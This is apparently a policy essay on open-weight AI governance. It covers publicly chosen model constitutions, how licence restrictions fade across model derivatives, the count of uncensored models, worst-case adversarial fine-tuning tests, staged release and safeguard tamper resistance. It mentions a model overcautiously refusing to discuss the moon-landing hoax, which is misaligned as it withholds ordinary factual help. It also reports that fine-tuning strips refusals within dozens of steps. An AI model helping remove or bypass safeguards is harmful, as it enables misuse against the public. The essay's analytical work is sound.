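Raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 points on the Elo scale means it won about 53% of comparisons, a margin that was only just statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. Its answers to political questions were two or three percentage points less similar to those of every American political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

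One model was more likely than the other to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's preference for objectivity.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed its constitution. Huang and colleagues say they had no method for doing this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The experiment showed that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public and that the principles make some difference, but a participant who voted for accessible answers still had no way to check whether the model gave them.

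The participants also had little power over later models. Anthropic adopted only one of the principles they had voted for, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025). Anthropic had asked the public for advice and remained free to ignore it. With an open model, a community can implement its decision itself.

### Community Models: constitutions that few people used

The Collective Intelligence Project later built a set of tools for doing this, which any group can apply to an open model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* explains that members write and vote on principles through Polis, and that group-aware consensus decides which ones go into the constitution. The tools do not retrain the model. Each time someone asks a question, the system takes four steps:

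1. It analyses the question in the light of the constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It checks the draft against the principles.
4. It revises the draft and shows the user the result.

When the principles are kept in the software around a model, a community can change its constitution without paying for another training run, though every answer takes more computing. However, anyone who copies only the weights gets a model without those principles.

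The organisation described its work with three communities, including Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy and Nigerian digital influencers. The journalists wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English, could explain technical ideas with local examples, and knew Sri Lanka's data-protection law. The influencers wanted a model that would warn them about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence, and suggest local solutions before outside help.

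The third group, Second Life Project, consists of people returning to society after long prison sentences. Its members wanted somewhere to ask questions they could not safely ask elsewhere, because therapists who work for parole departments can report what they hear to parole agents. Their constitution required the model to always recommend talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer. A general-purpose chatbot might well suggest calling the parole officer or a therapist first, and a panel of outside experts would probably have missed the danger.

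All three communities finished their constitutions and got working models, but the people who wrote the principles often made little use of them. The Collective Intelligence Project offers several explanations. Most people use a chatbot alone, for their own tasks, and can usually get what they want by describing it to a leading commercial model. People also tend to think of abstract values before concrete needs. Participants readily agreed that a model should be fair, but found it much harder to say what a fair answer looks like or where existing models fall short.

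The organisation publishes no usage figures, and it did not compare the models with an ordinary chatbot instructed to follow the same principles. The models may have been worse than commercial ones or just unnecessary, and in either case a successful vote was poor evidence that anyone wanted them.

It concludes that communities should concentrate on systems that individuals cannot adjust for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system, or a court's case-management tools. This seems right, since a patient cannot rewrite the hospital's instructions to the model. But this focus also brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove. Patients can write a constitution for the model, but it takes effect only if the hospital, which runs the model, agrees to use it.

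### The case for many standards

Supporters of local standards point out that every model already reflects somebody's values. Peter and Devlin note that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this in 2022, when they wrote that no one could train a system to suit everybody's preferences at once. Models tend to reflect the preferences of their developers and the people they hire to rate answers. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, adds evidence in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the less well GPT's answers match its people's values.

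Tang wants communities to have assistants tuned to their own history, dialect and norms, and argues that a small group of researchers cannot make these judgements for the whole world. Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to a wave of AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. The government sent 200,000 text messages at random and assembled 447 citizens representative of the population, who deliberated in groups of ten. Within months, parliament unanimously supported new laws. Tang, who took part in the effort, says the advertisements had disappeared by 2025.

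This is good evidence that ordinary people can reach sensible decisions about AI quickly. It is weaker evidence that a community can choose the values of a local model, because the citizens were helping to make a law that the state could enforce, and nobody had to train a model to follow their conclusions.

Peter and Devlin think some uses of AI need more local control than others. They compare two imaginary systems. One is a chatbot that informs voters about an election. If each party aligned its own version, voters could hear only what they already believed, so Peter and Devlin want a public body to oversee a single system that presents the range of reasonable views. The other is a model that supplies dialogue for video game characters. Each community could train a small add-on to a shared open model to govern how characters from that community speak, and could license the add-on to game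 studios. It would not need other communities' consent, and members who disliked the add-on could make their own.

The comparison suggests that local standards work best when one community's choice doesn't affect the choices of others. The prison-leavers' model and a Sinhala-speaking assistant for journalists clearly meet this condition. An election chatbot does not, because its users help choose a government for people who don't use it.

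### Objections to local standards

Before a community can vote on a model's values, someone has to decide who belongs to it. The voters on a constitution for a Hausa model could be everyone who speaks Hausa, people in northern Nigeria, or only those who already use the model, and each group could choose different principles. Letting the holders of a digital token decide is roughly the same as selling votes, which favours people with money. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), several experiments in collective decision-making funded by OpenAI ran into biased selection of participants, frequent shifts in public opinion and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

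There may be no neutral way for a community to start choosing a model's values. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which uses Denmark as its example of a country building its own open model, acknowledges that whoever designs the process makes choices that no vote has yet authorised. It says the designers should therefore be open about who they are and who gave them the task.

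An organised group may also try to take over the process, and slogans make this easier. When people can write whatever they like, some submit phrases such as "Family Values", which *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says may express a considered position or merely signal loyalty to a political side. Whoever interprets the phrase can then steer the model. Group-aware consensus makes it hard for a faction to force a principle through, but quite easy to block one. In the earlier example, eight people out of 100 were enough to block a statement that 83 supported. Random recruitment is a better defence than an open invitation, because activists cannot choose to be in the sample.

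Beltoft and colleagues tested their process against such attacks in a computer simulation. A thousand simulated citizens proposed provisions, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Developers held half the committee's seats, and citizens chosen by lot held the rest. Malicious citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, but the process reliably kept at least 90% of the constitution harmless until these citizens made up more than 55% of the population.

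The simulation, however, assumed that every developer was honest. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, typically nothing harmless was left in the constitution if developers held a quarter of the seats, but it stayed almost entirely harmless if they held three-quarters. Beltoft and colleagues recognise that this protection reduces citizens' power. It would not protect a community that wants its own standard because it distrusts developers.

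In the simulation, attackers also kept many good proposals out of the constitution just by disputing every provision they reviewed, which created a backlog. Even with no attackers, the committee could not keep up, and only 77% of harmless proposals made it in.

A procedure that rewards agreement may select vague principles, which give a model the least guidance. Nearly everyone can support "be respectful", so it scores high in every group, while a precise rule, such as one about jokes at the expense of religion, divides people and drops out. The 2023 experiment also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. For example, a model told to be both honest and kind still has to decide what to tell someone who has written a bad novel.

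The Collective Intelligence Project now recommends starting with specific questions that existing models get wrong. Community members would find it easier to vote on two answers to a parole question than on the meaning of fairness, and testers could later check which answer the model gave.

The most serious objection is that a community's values can harm people outside it. Group-aware consensus measures agreement only among those who vote, so a community that agreed on harassing its neighbours would give that principle a high score. Peter and Devlin accept that treating all local values as equally valid can excuse oppression, and that communities advocating violence should arguably not get a platform. They suggest that game studios might have to moderate what their models produce, which would put a central authority back in charge of the hardest cases.

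### Would a shared minimum help?

Several researchers want communities to make their own choices within common limits. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) proposes that communities shape the norms of the systems they use while respecting "broader societal constraints". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that users and groups adapt their AI within limits and that governments set the overarching standards.

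The Danish proposal would make human-rights commitments and firm prohibitions a relatively fixed core, and the committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if members agree. It is contested if an informed disagreement about values persists between groups, in which case the constitution keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's. It is underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

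When a provision is contested, the model might present both views, follow the majority's wording unless a particular service chooses the minority's, or refer the question to a person. Keeping the minority's wording also lets outsiders notice if the same group loses every time. This approach handles disagreement better than voting until only bland principles are left, but Beltoft and colleagues have not yet trained a model on such a constitution.

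A shared minimum makes it less important to get a community's membership right, because a badly chosen group can do less harm if some things are off limits to every community. But it does little to make values less vague, and may make them vaguer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that people in different places interpret the same ethical value differently. Communities could therefore all agree on "dignity" and build models that behave in incompatible ways. The same paper found that local people often adopt systems from elsewhere without helping to design them. If a few rich countries or companies write the minimum, that pattern will repeat.

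A permanent core also makes capture more rewarding. In the Danish simulation, a fifth of newly settled provisions became part of the core, where nobody could challenge them even if they were harmful. Beltoft and colleagues say a real process might allow reviews of the core. It probably should, with a higher threshold for changing the core.

A short list of specific prohibitions is more promising than a statement of common values. Sri Lankan journalists and Danish civil servants may never agree on what respect requires, but they can agree that a model should not help anyone make a nerve agent, and a tester in either country can check whether it does. Each community can decide how its model handles tone, language, religion and local law. Such a list would protect outsiders from a community that is careless or badly advised, but not from one that wants to hurt them, because that community already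 has the weights and will leave the prohibitions out.

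## What happens to a standard when a model is copied and modified?

A community can deliberately leave a prohibition out of its model. Restrictions also disappear without anyone deciding to drop them, because whoever uploads a modified version has to restate them and often doesn't.

People make derivatives of a model by fine-tuning it, training a small add-on file (an adapter) that adjusts it, or combining its weights with those of other models. They can also quantise it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranged the related ones into family trees. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct children were quantised copies, and only two of the 18, both fine-tunes,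 had children of their own.

Most derivatives come from a few base models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. The largest recent count of derivatives is in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent on Hugging Face in October 2025. The number of derivatives is somewhat lower because a merged model has more than one parent.

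Each of these operations produces a new set of numbers. The licence, the model card and the parent's name are stored separately as text, so somebody has to supply them again for each new version. Ordinary software handles this better because package managers such as npm read a file that lists a program's version, its licence and the other programs it depends on. Hugging Face relies on what uploaders type in, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse empty.

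### What survives in the four copies

Suppose the developer in the earlier example released copy A under a licence with an acceptable-use policy that forbids weapons work, and reported in A's model card how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. The insurance firm names A as the parent of copy B but leaves the licence field blank. B's model card describes the claims data but doesn't mention refusals.

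| Copy | Model card | Use policy | Named parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | Complete | In the licence | None, since it is the original |
| B, the insurance firm's fine-tune | Short, and only about the firm's changes | Missing | A |
| C, the anonymous re-upload | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| D, the private offline copy | Whatever its operator saved | Whatever its operator saved | Whatever its operator saved |

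The firm's short card is typical. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests software wrote them. A visitor to B can still follow the link to A and read the policy there. If a hobbyist then quantises B and names only B as the parent, a visitor to the new page has to follow two links to find the policy, and can do so only while the pages for A and B are both online.

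Copying and modifying a model can damage the record of where it came from and how its makers tested it, the legal notice of what the developer forbids, and the behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. One can survive without the others. If someone republishes a model unaltered but without its record or legal notice, the copy keeps the original's refusals. Someone else could name the parent model and attach the original licence in full, but publish a version modified to refuse nothing.

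A record can also survive copying but become false once the model is modified. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) found the same passages about ethics, word for word, in many repositories (the pages that hold a model's files). If the insurance firm had pasted A's refusal results into its own card, the card would look more complete, but the results would describe the model as it was before the firm changed it.

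### How fast do the restrictions disappear?

To measure how long the legal notice lasts, Xu and colleagues collected the details of 2,142,823 public model repositories and looked for a licence in each repository's tags, model card and any separate licence file. If they found only the name of a well-known licence, they used its standard text. An uploader could therefore preserve evidence of the licence by filling in one field correctly.

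A program then scored each licence for restrictions on harmful uses. It gave points for references to an acceptable-use policy, for known families of restrictive licence, and for words such as "weapon", "surveillance" or "malware" when they appeared near a prohibition. Requiring a nearby prohibition stopped it from counting licences that mention a harm without forbidding anything. To check the program, the researchers used 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled independently, and resolved the disagreements between the two sets of labels. The program found 81 of the 89 licences that restricted harmful uses and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

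The researchers started from 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no known parent. They followed these models' descendants for up to ten steps, which gave them 133,812 models, and calculated how many still showed a restriction at each step. The share fell along a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps, meaning that half the evidence is gone after 1.31 rounds of copying or modification:

share remaining after *n* steps = 0.5^(*n*/1.31)

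This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The curve fits the data closely, though the observed shares can differ slightly from these figures.

The study's other main result is that from the seventh generation on, at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence to determine whether restrictions apply. This figure is based on whether an auditor could reach a conclusion either way, whereas the half-life is based on whether a restriction was still visible. An auditor cannot reach a conclusion if licence information is missing for the model or one of its ancestors, or if someone merged models with conflicting terms and left too little evidence to settle the conflict.

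A model can do well on the half-life calculation and badly on the audit, or the reverse. If someone fine-tunes a restricted model and releases the result under the permissive MIT licence, the restriction is gone, but an auditor can see what happened. A derivative that displays the restriction but has an ancestor with no licence information counts as showing the restriction and as impossible to audit. The half-life calculation can also count a model several times if it descends from several restricted models, while the audit counts each model once.

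The records are less durable than the figure of seven generations suggests. Only 38% of direct children were auditable. The share moved above and below 50% between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues consider auditing to have failed once the share drops below 20%, and they call the generation where this happens the "governance horizon". With a 40% threshold, the horizon would have been one generation.

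The first step away from the original model also matters most in practice. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of model downloads go to models two or more derivations from the original. It also found that licences with acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of downloads, so more restrictions can be lost when a model is modified.

Uploaders sometimes replace a restrictive licence with a different one instead of leaving the licence field blank. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, mostly with looser terms for the child. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Uploaders who changed the licence on a Gemma derivative most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires that copy or restricts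 use. The 15% is a share of all pairs, including many whose parent licence had no restrictions to lose, which helps explain why it is so much lower than the rate of loss that Xu and colleagues found.

Merging adds a small further risk. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of merged models had a permissive licence when some of their parents had restrictions and others did not, compared with 4.5% when all the parents whose licences they could score had restrictions.

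Developers are even less likely to keep the notice when they build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced models into software projects and found that 91.1% of the projects had permissive licences, whatever the models' own terms. This may not always breach the model's licence, since an application's code can have its own licence. But a person who reads only the application's licence won't learn what the model's developer prohibited.

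Xu and colleagues compared these results with the Python Package Index, where programmers share software. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivative software to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depended on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.3 and 0.42 through the fifth. They conclude that restrictions can survive in an open ecosystem if software records the connections automatically. The comparison supports this for long chains, but the steep initial drop suggests that automatic records don't prevent people from choosing looser terms. The comparison is also rough, because a licence's strictness is a different measure from whether a restriction remains visible.

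### What missing evidence cannot show

A model with no licence information isn't necessarily dangerous. Xu and colleagues measured whether outsiders could find a restriction, and had no information about how anyone used the models. The insurance firm's copy B would therefore fail their audit even if it only summarised claims. A missing notice also doesn't cancel a legal obligation, though whether the notice binds later users at all depends on licence law.

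The study also examined one site at one time, so it cannot show whether the problem is getting worse. It covered only licences, so a warning solely in a model card did not count as a restriction.

Other gaps could make the true loss larger. Xu and colleagues could follow a model only if its tags, card or name revealed its parent. Copy C would not appear among A's descendants because it would look like a new model with no history, and Copy D would not appear because it isn't on the site.

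### Would compulsory labels help?

Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that a host might impose on models with no usable licence information. The first would give such a model the strictest terms found among its ancestors. The second would pass terms down only when all the labelled ancestors had the same terms. The third, mandatory declaration, would also pass terms down, but if no ancestor had any terms, the host would label the model restricted by default.

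The simulations varied the share of unlabelled models that the host managed to cover, and each was run 500 times. The table gives the average number of steps before the auditable share fell to 20%. It omits the rule requiring agreement among ancestors because the results were almost the same as for the strictest-terms rule.

| Unlabelled models covered | Strictest ancestor's terms | Mandatory declaration |
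|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

At 75% coverage, results under either rule varied widely around the average, from seven or eight steps to more than 30, depending on which models the host happened to reach. A single unlabelled ancestor can make every model below it impossible to audit, so missing a few heavily used models can cancel much of the benefit of labelling the rest.

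Mandatory declaration did better at partial coverage because a model cannot inherit terms that its ancestors lack. However, the default label does not show what the original developer wanted. It would mark a model as restricted even if its maker had meant to release it without conditions, so an auditor could get a clear but wrong answer. The simulation also left out uploaders who lie about the licence or, like the person behind copy C, conceal the parent.

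Even so, a compulsory licence field looks worthwhile. Honest uploaders could fill it in with little effort, and it would help most in the first few generations, where most derivatives are. For longer chains, Xu and colleagues recommend records that stay attached to a model as people change it, such as cryptographic signatures.

### When the behaviour changes

Even with a perfect record, a model's behaviour can change. Fine-tuning alters the weights that produce refusals, and it can weaken those refusals unintentionally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which further training on harmless data reduced a model's safety. The insurance firm could therefore train its copy only on claims forms and end up with a model more willing to discuss biological weapons. Its staff probably wouldn't notice, because they would test whether the model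 handles claims correctly. They would have to repeat the developer's refusal tests on copy B to find out.

Other people remove safeguards deliberately, and many publish the result. The fullest recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
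| Repackaged copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards or causing other harm | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

Leaving out the datasets gives 12,182 model repositories, well under 1% of the more than two million models on the site but still a wide choice for anyone who wants one. The total is approximate because 10a Labs found candidates mainly by searching for telltale words and had an AI model sort them. Models are easy to miss if their uploaders don't advertise what they did. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tried to find such models by inferring which ones lacked safeguards from the datasets and parent models they shared with known examples.

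The number of modified models has risen quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure is lower than 10a Labs' total because it covers only one technique.

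Some people want a model that doesn't refuse because they write fiction, do security research or are irritated by needless refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. It judged the other 75% ambiguous, because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

Altered models are hard to withdraw because other people repackage them. They had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, usually under different accounts and sometimes on different sites, so the copies stay online even if the altered model's maker or Hugging Face deletes the original.

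## What can be required before the weights are released?

Until the weights are public, the developer holds every copy, so a decision to retrain the model, postpone it or cancel the release applies to all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that after release, the developer can no longer recall or correct every copy. Hugging Face, for example, can delete one uncensored copy of a model while others stay online.

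Any requirement that depends on controlling every copy has to take effect before release. It might come from a law, a coalition's membership rules or the developer's own policy. It could limit how dangerous the model may be, require tests, specify who gets access first, or restrict what the model learns in training.

### How dangerous is too dangerous?

In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer weigh four factors before deciding whether to publish a model.

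| Dimension | What the developer has to judge | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, often with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm with it | More people can get the model and alter it |
| Enabling capability | What the model could do without its safeguards | The developer has to count what a well-resourced attacker could add by fine-tuning |
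| Societal resilience | How well society could withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can use the model too, but may not adapt as fast as attackers |

A model is too dangerous to publish when its environment, the likely attackers and its capabilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They give no formula, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

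The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. If two models give equally good advice on growing a pathogen, the open-weight one is more dangerous because more people can alter it and its developer can't reduce the risk by monitoring and banning users, as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, but they say it could rise over time if the many outsiders who study open models prove good at finding threats.

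Societal resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues say the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one, and their example of preparation is compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But a developer that publishes weights makes them available in every country at once, including those where nobody checks such orders. It would be safer to judge the release by the least prepared country.

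The 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example runs on one consumer graphics card, so its developer has to expect every kind of attacker, from ordinary users who modify nothing to groups with the resources of a rival developer. It would then put the model in one of the framework's three zones:

- **Green**, if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone had removed the refusals. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and keeps collecting reports of problems.
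- **Yellow**, if the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the model hosts. The developer might let vetted researchers in first, approve each download or offer the model only through its own servers.
- **Red**, if the model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, such as those it sets for biological threats. The developer holds the model back and evaluates it again.

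The usual measures for yellow-zone models, such as checking who the customers are and restricting what they can ask, stop working once the weights are public. These measures therefore work only while the developer limits who holds the weights, and a single approved user could defeat them by leaking the weights.

### Testing the model that an attacker could make

In a worst-case evaluation, a developer modifies its own model as an attacker would and measures what the result can do, as Meta and Thinking Machines do. The developer of the example model would learn more from how well a version of copy A modified this way answers questions about pathogens than from how often copy A itself refuses them.

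OpenAI ran such an evaluation before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained an almost finished version of the model to stop refusing, and used OpenAI's most effective training methods to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a high level of capability in that area.

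The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Tests | Hostile gpt-oss against o3 | Hostile gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
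| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the most capable, though not clearly ahead on every test |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | Three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Equal or worse | Not compared |

Even after the hostile training, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In the simulated networks, neither it nor o3 could complete an attack without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with its knowledge of hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that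 the model did not reach High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release carried little marginal risk, meaning that it added little to the risk from what people can already get elsewhere. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

The comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training. This makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing. The worst-case estimate is less secure, because a real attacker might have more data and better tools, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and thought that even small open models might reach High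 capability if progress continued.

Few developers can afford an attack on that scale. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how capable the model is. They want the most intensive tests and an outside audit for a model that surpasses the best closed models, but would accept a simplified evaluation for one that is well behind them. Before developers decide how large a model to train, Tse and colleagues also want them to estimate how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards, because evidence suggests that this difference increases with model size. A developer that later changes the training data, the model's tools or the form of release should repeat the affected tests.

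### Few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, though some of these meant data used late in training. Only OpenAI's report included a worst-case evaluation, and none described a staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but customers and regulators can't rely on unreported tests.

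A larger review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It argues that developers test open models with methods designed mainly for closed ones, and that these methods miss risks specific to open release. The review proposes four evaluation approaches for open models and checks whether developers used them on 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family was tested with all four, and most with none. The review ended before Thinking Machines tested and released Inkling, so practice may have improved a little since.

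One difficulty is that nobody has settled how to do the test well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing as necessary but uncommon, and says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Attackers can modify a model in many ways, and a safeguard that withstands one may fail against another. A standard that only required "adversarial testing" would let a developer choose a weak attack and report a reassuring result. The standard would need to specify the attacker's resources, as OpenAI did, and require the developer to publish an outline of its methods.

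Commercial incentives also discourage developers from testing whether modified versions of their models are dangerous. A developer that finds they are has a reason to withhold a product it has already paid to train, and it has to explain a finding that rivals who skipped the test don't have.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines has proposed widening access to its more capable models in stages. Z.AI tried a short version of this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, it reserved some access for selected security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner,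 a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.AI had reason to be careful. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives figures from the company's own model card. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 24.4 for the previous version. On CyberGym, which tests finding them, it scored 84.5, slightly above the 83.8 of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. According to the model card, these abilities emerged faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

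The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The delay gave some defenders a head start. eWeek reports that Z.AI also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects. But attackers can exploit a vulnerability until someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and two weeks is a short time for that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a later study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

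Z.AI had also built protections against malicious requests into the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these were easy to bypass in most of their simulated tests, and judged that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so their assessment deserves some caution. They acknowledged that the model would also help people defend their systems.

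Tse and colleagues' framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of choosing a suitable way to release a model, but Z.AI employees helped to write it, so the endorsement is not independent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.AI delayed the full release for a period it had announced at the start, then gave up control entirely. Staged release does more when the developer says in advance which findings would stop the next stage and is prepared not to proceed.

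Some technical schemes would let a developer share a model without handing over a complete, usable copy. In one, the user's computer would run part of the model while the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues note that constant communication between the two would slow the model down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Developers could instead encrypt a model so that it works only with their help, but existing methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the example model. For now, a developer that wants to keep control has to run the model itself or trust the people who download it.

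### Which safeguards last?

Extra safety training before release helps against deliberate misuse only if its effects survive later tampering. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open-weight releases it covers from Google, Meta and xAI. Casper and colleagues found no mention of training for tamper resistance in any of the ten reports they examined.

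Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, refusals and attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have typically failed within dozens of steps. Inventors of stronger methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other teams attack them, the best last only several hundred steps. A standard that requires tamper resistance should therefore require someone other than the inventor to measure it.

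The most durable safeguard so far is applied much earlier, when the training data is chosen. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training text, so the model never learned the subject properly. The filtering had several stages and took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Casper and colleagues report that this safeguard withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts the improvement from choosing training data carefully at about tenfold. Casper and O'Brien worked on both the original study and the survey, but other teams have also found that filtering reduces what models know about biological risks. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which it did so without harming performance on unrelated tasks.

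Thousands of training steps may still be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The safeguard could do more to stop an attacker who lacks good specialist text to train on, but it is unclear how often a lack of such text would delay attackers.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about biological threats when given relevant material, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A model that knows little biology may, like a novice, be worse at finding the right paper by itself, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

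OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss was no weaker at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving biology datasets is a much milder measure than trying to remove a dangerous subject, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter, but developers usually publish too little about what they removed to allow a precise comparison.

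Filtering has drawbacks too. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, and a vaccine researcher may need the knowledge that a developer has left out. Some knowledge, such as how to find software flaws, is too useful to remove at all. GLM-5.3 finds flaws for people who fix software as well as for those who attack it, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can separate the two uses. If a filter misses something, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

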